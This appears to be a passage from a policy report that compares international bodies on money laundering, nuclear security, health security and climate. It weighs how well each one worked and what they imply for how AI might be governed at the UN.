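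The pressure also changes laws more easily than practice. Nershi's *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (2024) notes that 96 per cent of states at least largely comply with the Recommendation to make money laundering a crime. Yet leaked records showed bankers at HSBC's Swiss arm helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and field experiments have found that banks often fail to screen customers properly, with banks in wealthy countries among the worst. In a 2025 study, the Task Force itself found that 69 per cent of the jurisdictions it had assessed had serious deficiencies in prosecuting terrorist financing, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance* (2025).

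To address paper compliance, the Task Force has used the second set of ratings, on results, since 2013, and it gives them more weight in the current round of reviews. This is a good but incomplete solution. A parliament can pass a law in months to get off a list, but training investigators and judges takes years, and reviewers often disagree about what an effective system looks like. Nobody has good data on how much laundering takes place, so it is still unclear whether these efforts have reduced it.

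### Forty members, 200 jurisdictions

The Task Force's rules apply to far more countries than have a vote on them. Al-Jarani, in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, argues that rich countries have imposed a failed model on poor ones, which lack the resources to apply it but comply for fear of the blacklist. A small island state with hardly any financial crime has to build much the same legal system as a banking centre. The countries on the Task Force's lists are indeed mainly poorer ones. Insight Threat Intelligence, in *Greylisted and Red Flags*, counted only three listed jurisdictions from the Global North: Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands. The Task Force has since removed Bulgaria and Monaco, according to *International cooperation* by FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial supervisor.

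The Task Force has made some concessions. Since October 2024 it has used criteria that focus scrutiny on its own members, other rich countries and those with large financial sectors. It considers the least developed countries for listing only if they pose a significant risk, and gives them two years to improve instead of one. It has also begun to invite guests from the regional bodies to its meetings, and Nigeria and Jamaica joined Kenya as guests in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). These reforms should spare some poor countries a listing, but guests are still far from being equal members. Every UN country would have had a vote if the General Assembly had written the rules.

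Charities have also complained about the Task Force, which after September 2001 described them as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. Some governments used its standard to justify restricting groups they disliked, and banks closed charities' accounts or held up payments to places such as Syria and Somalia. The Task Force dropped the phrase in 2016. In 2023 it rewrote the standard so that governments should act only where they have identified a risk, and in proportion to it. Charities also lobbied for safeguards in resolution 2462, including warnings against banks cutting them off.

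Banks don't have to follow the change in tone. A small charity or a bank in a poor country brings in little profit, and dropping it is cheaper than investigating it. Morse says that Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks willing to deal with them often have only one left. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* (Morse 2020) also links stricter financial rules to lower exports from weaker economies, because banks there find it harder to finance trade. Global Relay's *FinCEN tells firms to revisit jurisdictional risk* reports that when the Task Force listed Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in 2026, the US regulator told banks to reassess the risks but to avoid "wholesale or indiscriminate de-risking". Banks still have a reason to drop these customers, because regulators fine them for taking on criminals but rarely for turning away honest customers.

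## Nuclear security: four summits that handed their work to existing agencies

Leaders of about 50 countries met at four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016 to discuss how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. They then ended the series and asked five existing institutions, including the UN, to continue the work. The Financial Action Task Force, by contrast, began with a one-year mandate and became permanent.

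### Thin rules for guarding nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Making either takes a large industrial plant that terrorists could hardly build, so the best defence is to stop them from stealing existing material. More than 50 countries have held such material, often in civilian research reactors, according to *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018).

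Governments have traditionally treated guarding nuclear material as their own responsibility. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports to the UN under their 1957 agreement, inspects sites to check whether governments are diverting material, but it offers only voluntary guidance and advice on protecting material from thieves. In 2004, Security Council resolution 1540 required every state to give nuclear material "appropriate effective" protection, but nobody has defined those words. UN members never gave the resolution's expert panel the authority or money to judge whether a country meets that standard, according to Roth and Bunn's *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans*.

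The main treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, dates from 1979 and at first dealt mostly with civilian material in international transport. In 2005 its parties agreed on an amendment that extended it to material in domestic use and storage, and to the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Two-thirds of the parties had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect, but only 34 states had done so by March 2010. Even the amended treaty leaves out military material, which makes up most of the world's stock, and provides for no inspections.

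### House gifts and gift baskets

President Obama announced the first summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009. It took place in Washington a year later, and others followed in Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* records 47 national delegations at the first summit, 38 of them led by a head of state or government. The heads of the UN, the IAEA and the European Union also attended.

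The organisers thought that almost 200 leaders would be too many to agree on much, so they chose countries from every region and with very different nuclear policies. The 53 countries that took part included India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as well as countries with no nuclear weapons. The summits covered only the security of nuclear material and, later, radioactive material, and left disarmament to the UN forums where governments were already arguing about it.

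Each summit adopted a communiqué by consensus, but individual countries made the more concrete promises, which diplomats called "house gifts". In 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to give up enough highly enriched uranium for four bombs, and it finished doing so in 2012, according to the White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016). From 2012, groups of countries also made joint pledges, or "gift baskets", on subjects such as smuggling, training centres and employees who might help thieves. These let willing governments go further than the communiqué without waiting for the rest to agree.

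Governments reported on their own progress, and all 53 countries submitted at least one report. Before the Seoul summit they rejected a proposal for a common reporting form, so the reports varied widely and the results were hard to add up, although many reports became longer and more specific over time. Kutchesfahani and colleagues counted more than 935 commitments over the four summits, while Obama told the last summit that countries had made about 260 and carried out three-quarters of them (White House, 2016). The two counts evidently use different definitions of a commitment, and the larger one relies mainly on governments' own reports.

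No country was legally required to bring a gift. But leaders knew they would meet again in two years and that others would ask what they had done, and the United States often helped pay for removing nuclear material.

### How much can the summits take credit for?

The figures below come from Kutchesfahani and colleagues, with two exceptions. The count of countries comes from the Arms Control Association's *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone* (2016), and the figure for ratifications in 2016 comes from the *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* (2016) by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

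| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with weapons-usable material | 32 (April 2010) | 22 (April 2016) |
| Ratifications of the 2005 amendment | 34 (March 2010) | 102 (April 2016) |
| Contributions to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Fund | €18 million (2011) | €47.5 million (2016) |
| IAEA-led peer reviews of nuclear security, per year | About 3.4 (1996–2009) | About 4 (2010–2016) |

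Countries removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of highly enriched uranium and plutonium during the summit years, enough for at least 150 nuclear weapons. That is well under 1 per cent of the thousands of tons that states have produced, but a terrorist group would need only a small amount.

Fourteen countries got rid of their last highly enriched uranium between December 2010 and August 2017. Five of them (Austria, Ghana, Jamaica, Serbia and Uzbekistan) never attended a summit. The United States had been helping other countries remove material since the 1990s and expanded this work after the attacks of September 2001, so some removals would probably have happened without the summits. Kutchesfahani and colleagues also compare the 22 countries that still held material with "more than 50" earlier, but most of that decline came before the first summit.

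The dates suggest that the summits sped up the shipments. Ukraine and Mexico both finished theirs in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit, and Argentina finished in April 2016, the month of the last summit. A government that has been putting off an expensive shipment has a good reason to complete it before its president attends a summit on nuclear security.

The amendment took effect in May 2016, and there is a fairly strong case for crediting the summits. Of the 35 participants that had not ratified it by March 2010, about 30 had done so by mid-2018, compared with roughly two-fifths of the countries that never attended. But participants tended to have more nuclear material, and so more reason to care about the treaty. They also lobbied other governments to ratify, which the comparison doesn't capture. About seven states a year ratified before the summits, and about 11 a year during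 them. At the old rate the amendment would have taken effect around 2019, so the summits may have brought it forward by about three years.

The summits did much less for peer review of how well countries protect their nuclear sites, and these reviews barely became more frequent. The summits also made little progress on military material, politically the hardest part of the problem.

### Five action plans and a contact group

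The handover began before the last summit. In 2014, 35 countries pledged to follow the IAEA's security recommendations and accept regular reviews (Roth, *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security*, 2024). The IAEA circulated the pledge to all its members as an official document, INFCIRC/869, which allowed countries outside the summits to join. China, India and Jordan signed up in 2016, bringing the total to 38 (White House, *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Highlights National Progress Reports*, 2016). A country that keeps this pledge writes the IAEA's voluntary guidance into its own regulations, which its nuclear operators must obey.

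In their last communiqué, the leaders at the Nuclear Security Summit (2016) ended the process "in this format" and reaffirmed the IAEA's central role. They also adopted action plans to support five institutions, two of which were partnerships. The United States and Russia founded the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in 2006 to run exercises and training. The Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction, which the G8 created in 2002, pays for security projects.

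The summit countries were only some of the members of these institutions, so they could not give them orders and could only promise how they would act as members. In the plan for the IAEA, for instance, they promised to "advocate for the IAEA to continue its leading role" in coordinating nuclear security work. Roth and Bunn followed up on the plans almost four years later and found that they mostly endorsed work already under way.

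| Institution | Examples of what the plan sought | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | A stronger role, regular ministerial meetings and reliable funding | Meetings and peer reviews continued, but spending on nuclear security fell |
| UN | Better use of resolution 1540 and a review meeting on the nuclear terrorism convention | Few countries attended the meeting, and a review of resolution 1540 added no new work on nuclear security |
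| INTERPOL | Information-sharing, training and help with investigations | Progress in every area, though an online course remained unfinished |
| Global Initiative | Exercises on detecting smuggled material and responding to attacks | Exercises continued, with little work on guarding facilities |
| Global Partnership | More members and a fund for urgent projects | Projects worth tens of millions of dollars, but no new members or urgent fund |

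INTERPOL's staff had helped shape their plan around what they already hoped to do, and they used it as a guide. This is probably why it fared better than some of the other plans.

A smaller group of countries also set up a Nuclear Security Contact Group through the Nuclear Security Summit's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016). It kept the officials who had prepared the summits in contact and was open to countries that had not attended them. Canada led it first, then Jordan. Without a leaders' meeting to prepare for, the group worked slowly, and by 2020 it was struggling to find new leadership.

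### The objections of Russia and the uninvited

Russia attended the first three summits but stayed away from the fourth. It objected to a selected group of states deciding what the UN, the IAEA and other organisations should do. This was a reasonable point of principle, though relations with the United States had also collapsed after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Laura Holgate, who led American preparations for the summits, writes in Kutchesfahani and colleagues' report that Russia later tried to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

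Some IAEA members that had not been invited similarly objected to letting a process in which they had no voice drive the agency's work. Roth and Bunn report that these objections made it difficult for the IAEA to pursue ideas from the summits, and that the agency has mostly avoided mentioning them. The selective invitations that helped countries reach agreement in 2010 therefore complicated the handover in 2016.

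But resentment can't explain all of the difficulty. At the IAEA's conference in December 2016, Holgate found that the countries arguing about money, military material and disarmament were essentially those that had been most active at the summits. They had set these disputes aside when their leaders met, but their ambassadors in Vienna resumed them.

### Did effort fall once leaders stopped meeting?

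The IAEA's conferences on nuclear security are the summits' closest successor. The number of ministers attending rose from 34 in 2013 to 47 in 2016 and 53 in 2020. But the 2016 ministerial session consisted of five-minute statements with no real discussion, and countries made no major new commitments. High attendance at the Global Dialogue on AI would not by itself show that countries are making an effort.

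The 2024 conference was the first to end without a ministerial declaration. Davenport (2024) reports in *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* that more than 130 states took part and that Iran blocked consensus. Roth explains that Iran objected to language on gender diversity. Australia and Kazakhstan, which presided, issued the text as their own statement, and most participants endorsed it. The summits' organisers could choose not to invite Iran, but the IAEA has to include it.

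Spending by the IAEA's nuclear security division also fell, from €38 million in 2016–2017 to €24 million two years later. Peer reviews continued at about four a year until the pandemic interrupted them. The amendment gained about 20 more parties by the end of 2019, but Roth wrote in 2024 that many older pledges, including INFCIRC/869, had faded.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has scored countries' nuclear security since 2012, and its index shows a slower decline. *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (Holgate, 2020) reports substantial improvement until 2018 and a marked slowdown afterwards, which it links to the end of the summits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Restore Forward Progress on Nuclear Security* reports that the median score of countries with weapons-usable material fell for the first time in 2023, by 2.5 points.

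The latest edition, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026), shows worse results. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reports that the United States dropped from 76 points to 66, the largest fall in the index's history, and that Russia lost seven points to reach 47. The two countries hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. Forty-seven countries still have not ratified the amendment. Twelve countries, however, have kept improving their own security and helping others.

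I think the end of the summits probably contributed to the slowdown before 2020, because new commitments dried up almost immediately, but it can't explain most of what came later. The index attributes the American fall mainly to the nuclear regulator's weakened independence, and the Russian fall to suspended cooperation and the production of more weapons-usable material. Roth thinks attention had already peaked several years before the last summit. Countries had also presumably done the easiest removals first. Holgate's judgement deserves some caution because she helped run the summits.

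The Global Initiative, one of the five institutions, had grown to 89 countries but paused because of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Romania started a replacement, but Russia, China and India have not joined it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026). The IAEA has kept its membership and its tasks. The summits did not visibly replace it or the UN, and they left the IAEA with a stronger treaty to work with.

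### Uranium and model weights

Nuclear history is a popular source of ideas for governing AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on it and found the same differences between the two technologies coming up repeatedly. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies develop most of it, its uses are much harder to verify, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which methods would fail for AI.

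Removal, the summits' most impressive achievement, is one of those methods. Once Ukraine had sent away its highly enriched uranium, nobody could steal it from Ukraine, and officials could weigh what had left. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall all the copies.

Advanced chips are a better match for uranium because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. But they don't emit radiation that inspectors could detect, and controlling them does little about model weights that are already public. The closest parallel may be protecting unreleased weights from theft. A company that guards them has to worry about its own employees, just as a nuclear plant does, and doesn't want to reveal its weak points to foreign reviewers.

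A planned ending also suits AI summits less well than it suited the nuclear ones. The nuclear summits' most durable results were acts that a government had to complete only once, such as shipping out uranium or ratifying a treaty. Peer review, funding and training need effort every year, and these stalled or declined. Most work on AI risk is also ongoing, because developers keep releasing new models that someone has to test. The nuclear summits could pass their work to an agency with almost 60 years of experience and its own nuclear security staff. If the AI summits ended now, the UN would have no comparable agency to take over testing models.

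## Epidemics: the Global Health Security Agenda and the WHO

Unlike the nuclear summits, which handed over their work as they ended, the Global Health Security Agenda handed over one part of its work and kept going. Members of this voluntary partnership, launched in Washington in 2014, had developed a way for outside experts to assess how well a country could handle an outbreak. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, took over the method in 2016, and 113 countries had used it by the end of 2021.

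### Governments graded themselves

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. Governments rewrote them in 2005, after SARS spread across four continents and killed 774 people. Each state must be able to detect an outbreak, respond to it, and report it to the WHO if it might cross borders. That takes laboratories, trained staff and a way for a village clinic to alert the capital.

States had until mid-2012 to build these capacities. Bell, Tappero and colleagues (2017) report in *Joint External Evaluation* that by 2016 only a third of states said they complied, even after two-year extensions in 2012 and 2014. Most governments also did not complete the required yearly self-assessments.

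Ebola showed how unreliable the grades could be. In March 2015, while the disease threatened to spread beyond Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the WHO's regional offices sent teams to check how prepared other countries were. In the Eastern Mediterranean region, 84 per cent of the countries assessed had reported contingency plans for ports, airports and border crossings, but the teams found them in only 30 per cent. All of the countries had reported a committee linking the relevant ministries, but only a quarter had one. The teams used an Ebola checklist, so they weren't measuring exactly the same thing, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

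The self-reports still had some value. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research on outbreaks between 2010 and 2016, in which a 10 per cent rise in capacity scores was associated with 14 to 20 per cent fewer outbreaks that threatened to cross borders.

### How the WHO acquired the tool

The Agenda's founders wanted to speed up compliance with the Regulations rather than write rival rules. According to Bell and colleagues, 26 countries took part in the launch in February 2014, along with the WHO and the international agencies for food and animal health. The partnership works through voluntary commitments, which members are "highly encouraged" to make, according to the Agenda's *Commitments to Deliver Change*.

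In September 2014, at a meeting in the White House, the Agenda's steering committee called for independent assessments of member countries. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) led the design of the assessment, working closely with Finland. Georgia, Peru, Portugal, Uganda, Ukraine and the United Kingdom volunteered to try it in 2015, and the WHO sent observers to several of the assessment visits.

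The WHO was moving in the same direction. In November 2014 a committee reviewing the Regulations recommended combining self-assessment with peer review and voluntary external evaluation. The World Health Assembly, where the WHO's member states make decisions, adopted that approach in May 2015, according to *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan*. By then the Agenda had a method ready to test. In January 2016 the WHO, the CDC and other partners met in Cairo to merge that method with the WHO's monitoring, and a month later they approved the result, the Joint External Evaluation.

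| | The Agenda's pilot, 2015 | Joint External Evaluation, first edition |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 11 areas, all on infectious disease | 19 areas, including chemical and radiation emergencies |
| Scoring | Three colours | 1 to 5, also shown in three colours |
| WHO's role | Observer | Organiser, with a secretariat in Geneva |
| Open to | Members who volunteered | Any country that asks |

*Analysis of sectoral participation in the development of Joint External Evaluations* (McPhee, Gronvall and Sell, 2019) describes the evaluation as a response to the Agenda. This description gives the WHO's review committee too little credit, but the WHO would probably have taken longer to produce a usable evaluation without the Agenda's pilots.

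The Regulations don't require a country to let foreign experts grade it, and governments might have fought for years over an amendment that did. They could accept the evaluations because these were voluntary. A government requests the visit, assesses itself first and agrees the scores with the visitors. A bad result doesn't put the country on a blacklist, as a bad review by the Financial Action Task Force can, and it may even bring in money, since the WHO runs a website that helps donors find gaps to fund. The weakness is that a government with something to hide need not request a visit.

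### Forty-eight questions for South Sudan

*Joint external evaluation of the international health regulations (2005) capacity* describes how South Sudan's evaluation began with a self-assessment. A team of 25 people from ministries including health, justice, wildlife and petroleum met from 16 to 20 October 2017 and scored the country on 48 indicators in the 19 areas, which range from immunisation and laboratories to food safety and border posts. A score of 1 means no capacity, 2 limited, 3 developed, 4 demonstrated and 5 sustainable.

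In the standard procedure, 8 to 12 foreign experts then spend about a week in the country. They go through the self-assessment with officials, one area at a time, and visit sites such as laboratories. The two sides agree on the scores and on three to five priority actions for each area. The WHO publishes the report, and the government is expected to use it to write a national plan with cost estimates, and to repeat the exercise every four or five years.

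The Agenda now uses the WHO's tool to measure its progress. Its members want more than 100 countries to score at least 4 in five or more areas by 2028, a target they originally set for 2024. According to the Global Health Security Agenda's *Progress to the GHSA 2028 Target*, the number of countries that met this standard rose from 32 in 2017 to 58 in 2023.

The same page lists South Sudan with four areas at 4 or above, one short of the target. That is surprisingly high for one of the world's poorest countries, and the method may explain it. The Agenda takes only the starting score from an external evaluation, then updates most areas from the government's annual self-report. This partly restores the self-grading that the evaluation was supposed to correct.

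The evaluation spread well beyond the Agenda's membership of about 70 countries. Tanzania was the first to take part, in February 2016, and all 47 countries in the WHO's African region had done so by April 2022, according to *Implementing Joint External Evaluations of the International Health Regulations (2005) capacities*. Evaluations have continued since the pandemic. Eleven experts from nine countries went to Vanuatu in June 2025, and the WHO planned to send 15 to Moldova in March 2026 for its second evaluation. Neither country is on the Agenda's membership list.

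### Did the scores predict anything?

The COVID-19 pandemic was a hard test of these scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* that the United States had scored 82 per cent in 2016 and Bangladesh 46 per cent, but the American death rate was four times Bangladesh's. Americans are older on average and more of them had other illnesses, so a fair comparison has to adjust for such differences.

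The largest of these studies, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, covers 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. The researchers adjusted infection rates for factors such as season, altitude and population density, and fatality rates for age and existing illness. They then looked for links between these adjusted rates and 28 factors that governments can influence. These included the Joint External Evaluation, where a country had done one, and the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking from the Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners.

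Neither measure of preparedness had a meaningful link to infections or fatality, but trust did. If the link is causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people might have cut infections by 40 per cent, and doing the same for trust in government might have cut them by 13 per cent. The evaluation's first edition had an area on risk communication, but none on whether the public would believe the message.

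Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, compared the scores of 91 countries with their COVID-19 deaths and their 2019 deaths from other communicable diseases, adjusting for age, income and access to health care, among other things. Countries with higher scores had more recorded COVID-19 deaths three months into the pandemic, but there was no significant difference after six or twelve months. They also had fewer deaths from other communicable diseases. Assuming the model uses natural logarithms, a score ten percentage points higher was associated with about 26 per cent fewer of these deaths. Lee and colleagues similarly found fewer deaths from influenza and pneumonia in countries with higher scores, but no link between scores and the COVID-19 fatality rate.

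Jain and colleagues suggest reasons for the difference. Health services already have tests and treatments for measles or tuberculosis, but they have to expand very quickly for a new virus. In April 2020 the United States had carried out nearly 4 million tests and Nigeria about 7,000. The evaluation mostly measures whether a laboratory system exists, and much less whether it could grow a hundredfold in a month. In a pandemic, presidents and prime ministers also make decisions that health agencies would make in a smaller outbreak.

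### The dispute over missing cases

Defenders of preparedness scores reply that well-prepared countries appeared to do worse because they counted more of their cases. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, divided reported cases by a research institute's estimates of all infections. By the end of 2021, rich countries had recorded 28 per cent of their estimated infections, and sub-Saharan Africa less than half of one per cent. After correcting for under-reporting, the researchers found that a 10 per cent higher score on the Global Health Security Index was associated with 13.5 per cent fewer infections in the first 100 days and 9 per cent fewer in the first 300.

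Undercounting helps explain the early positive correlations, but that doesn't validate the Joint External Evaluation. Ledesma and colleagues used it only as a secondary measure. Their main results come from an edition of the Index published well into the pandemic, and one of them works at the Nuclear Threat Initiative. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* used estimates from the same institute as Ledesma and colleagues did, also corrected for missing cases, and found no meaningful link, so undercounting can't be the whole explanation.

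Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher Index scores were associated with more deaths per person early in the pandemic but fewer by July 2021.

Another defence is that the WHO meant the evaluation to help each government find its own gaps and plan how to close them, not to rank countries. That is true, and a poor country that raises its laboratory score from 1 to 2 has achieved something even if a richer neighbour has a 4. Still, if the indicators describe real preparedness, countries with higher scores should do better on average. They seem to do so in ordinary outbreaks, but the evidence that they do in a new pandemic is weak, and only about half of countries had volunteered for evaluation in time for these studies.

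The WHO published a third edition in June 2022 that draws on experience from the pandemic. According to *Leveraging International Health Regulations (2005) to enhance health security*, it has 56 indicators, up from the original 48.

### Whose security?

Critics of "health security" think it directs money towards the diseases rich countries fear and away from those that kill most people in poor ones. In 2017, for instance, campaigners warned the G20's health ministers against a "global North security perspective", Health Policy Watch reported. The Agenda is open to the same criticism because an American agency led the design of its assessment, and one of the assessment's 19 areas is the link between public health and security authorities. African countries, many of which depend on foreign aid for health care, supplied 44 of the 96 published reports that Jain and colleagues collected, while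 the Americas supplied two.

Supporters can reply that governments ask for these evaluations and write the plans that follow. Higher scores are also linked to fewer ordinary deaths, which suggests that the same laboratories and trained staff help against everyday diseases, though it doesn't prove that the evaluations saved lives. The current edition covers health service provision and infection control, which weren't separate areas in 2016, so the WHO has moved some way towards the critics' position.

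The security framing is also a deliberate way of raising money. In October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a national security asset, rather than as optional health spending (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). Finance ministries may well find that more persuasive. The risk is that governments paying for their own security will want to choose which countries and diseases their money goes to.

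### The founder leaves the WHO

The WHO's rules have expanded since the pandemic. Amendments to the International Health Regulations took effect in 2025 and introduced a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency", according to Al Majalla's *2025 global health achievements and 2026 priorities*. In May 2025 the World Health Assembly also adopted a binding Pandemic Agreement, but governments haven't finished its annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The Assembly is expected to consider the annex in May 2027, according to Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness*. States can sign the Agreement only after that, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to the Orlando Advocate's *The race to build a pandemic-proof world*.

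The United States has rejected both texts and formally left the WHO in January 2026. It had provided about a fifth of the organisation's operating budget and owed $278 million in dues when it left, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*. The WHO maintains that the withdrawal isn't complete until the United States pays. Argentina has also announced its departure (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

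The United States still pursues health security. In its *America First Global Health Strategy* (2025), the State Department promises to "stop outbreaks before they reach our shores" through agreements with individual countries. Congress approved $1.1 billion for such bilateral work for 2026, not far below the $1.25 billion for 2024, according to *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2025, since updated) by KFF, an American health research group. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in May 2026, the United States responded as quickly as it had to the previous two outbreaks.

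These agreements can compete directly with the WHO. Under the planned annex, countries would share pathogens through a common system and get fair access to vaccines in return. A government that promises the same samples to the United States in exchange for aid has less to bargain with at the WHO. Namibia refused American demands for health data and pathogen information, and the United States will stop funding its HIV programme after 2027, according to Health Policy Watch. A country that depends more on American money might not feel able to refuse.

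### Could the Agenda become a way round the WHO?

A country can join the Agenda without belonging to the WHO, since even companies can join. The United States could therefore, in principle, have built a rival system around the Agenda, but it has instead dealt with governments one by one. The Agenda helped make this easier, because American health security partnerships grew from 17 countries in 2014 to more than 50 in 2024, and those contacts don't go through the WHO.

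The Agenda would make a poor substitute for the WHO. It has no treaty, can't oblige a government to report an outbreak, and relies on the WHO's evaluations to know whether its members are improving. After it gave away the tool, less of its work was unique. Its third phase runs until the end of 2028, but the Global Health Security Agenda's *GHSA Steering Group Meeting* (2025) lists "Re-energizing GHSA 2028" as an item for the June 2025 meeting of the steering group, chaired by Ethiopia. A month later the partnership was still drafting its terms of reference, according to the Global Health Security Agenda's *2025 GHSA Expression of Interest Form* (2025).

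The WHO kept the task it had taken over. It has lost its largest funder and the help of the CDC's experts, who led many of the early missions, but it still organised an evaluation in Moldova two months after the Americans left. The Global Health Security Agenda's *Membership* page lists both the United States and the WHO, though the page is a few years out of date. If both are still active members, the Agenda may be more useful now as one of the few places where American and WHO officials can plan together.

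## Climate: the Asia-Pacific Partnership and the Kyoto Protocol

The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a non-binding group launched in 2006, promised to support the Kyoto Protocol, although two of its six founders, the United States and Australia, had refused to ratify it. The founders of the Global Health Security Agenda, by contrast, wanted governments to comply faster with a treaty that nearly all of them had joined.

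That treaty was the Kyoto Protocol. Governments had agreed in the 1992 UN climate convention to prevent dangerous climate change, but the convention set no binding limits on emissions. In 1997 they added the Protocol, which set binding limits for rich countries but none for developing countries. Rich countries' emissions were to average about 5 per cent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The Protocol took effect in February 2005, and the Partnership's founders announced their plan that July. An outside body could therefore displace more of the UN's role in climate than in civilian AI, where the UN has no binding rules.

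### "Complement, but not replace"

The Asia-Pacific Partnership's *Vision Statement of Australia, China, India, Japan, the Republic of Korea* (2005), written by those five countries and the United States, states that their partnership "will complement, but not replace, the Kyoto Protocol". In its charter, adopted in Sydney on 12 January 2006, the Asia-Pacific Partnership (2006) described its purposes as "intended to complement but not replace" the Protocol. It kept those words when it amended the charter in October 2007.

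In the vision statement, the founders promised that the Partnership would be "consistent with" the 1992 convention, but only that it would "complement" Kyoto. Yu (2019), in *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization*, takes this to mean that the Partnership could conflict with Kyoto without breaking that promise. The charter makes that reading less certain because it adds consistency with "other relevant international instruments", which could include Kyoto.

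At the launch, Australian foreign minister Alexander Downer said the pact was "not to be seen as a competitor to the Kyoto Protocol", the news agency AFX reported. According to Yu, the founders stressed complementarity partly to win over Japan, which had a binding target under a treaty named after one of its own cities and was the last of the six to join. The wording is therefore better evidence of what it took to recruit Japan than of what Washington and Canberra wanted. China's description of the UN as the "main channel" for AI may likewise be weak evidence of what China wants.

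The Asia-Pacific Partnership's promise to complement the Kyoto Protocol, not replace it, is old enough to test, unlike most such promises. The Partnership broke that promise if it took participants, tasks or authority from Kyoto. It complemented Kyoto if it cut emissions that Kyoto would not have cut, or made its members more willing to accept commitments at the UN.

### Half the world's emissions and eight task forces

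The six founders of the Asia-Pacific Partnership produced 51.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Asia-Pacific Partnership On Clean Development And Climate* (2007). They also had about half of the world's population and economy. Canada became the seventh member in October 2007.

The Asia-Pacific Partnership's charter placed few obligations on member governments and set no emissions targets or deadlines. Each government decided how far to take part, paid its own costs and could leave on 90 days' notice. A committee of all the members made decisions by consensus, and the United States government ran the office that supported it.

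Officials and companies worked together in eight task forces. Five covered industries that produce energy or use a lot of it: aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, coal mining, and steel. The other three covered cleaner fossil energy, renewable energy, and power generation and transmission. In the cement task force, experts from the more advanced countries visited factories in the less advanced ones and recommended better equipment and ways of running it. The task forces began with nearly 100 projects and activities.

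The partnership had little money. The Bush administration proposed $52 million for the 2007 budget year, according to *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2006). The U.S. Department of State later put the American commitment at up to $47 million, which would have been about half a million dollars per project. Australia promised A$100 million over five years, according to an announcement reproduced in Pick-upau's *The inaugural meeting of the Asia-Pacific Partnership* (2006). These sums can pay for studies, visits and training, but a single large power plant costs more than the American and Australian commitments combined.

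### Savings that nobody measured

The U.S. Department of State claimed results for the partnership. It expected energy labels on Chinese television sets to save 17.7 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, as much as taking three million cars off the road. It also credited a $500,000 American grant with attracting $120 million of investment for a power plant in Shanxi, in northern China, that would burn methane from coal mines.

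Both savings figures were forecasts. The Shanxi plant is a rather good example of the Partnership and the Kyoto Protocol working together. American money helped to prepare the project, and the World Bank had agreed to buy emission credits from it under a scheme created by the Protocol, which made it more profitable. Those credits, and support from a second American-led group on methane, make the plant a poor example of what the Partnership achieved alone.

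Little was done to check whether the Partnership's projects worked. In one of its flagship projects, the cement task force's Centre of Excellence, more than 1,500 researchers and engineers took part in seminars and exchanges, but Yu found no follow-up evaluation of whether their companies had improved. The project also missed some of its own goals, such as filling gaps in the data.

*Sector-specific Activities as the Driving Force towards a Low-Carbon Economy* (Fujiwara, 2012) reports that most participants valued the exchange of information and the contacts they made. They saw the lack of funding and of capacity to collect data as obstacles. The lack of data helps explain why there is no reliable estimate of the Partnership's effect on emissions. Researchers would need to know what each factory emitted before and after, and what it would have emitted without the Partnership.

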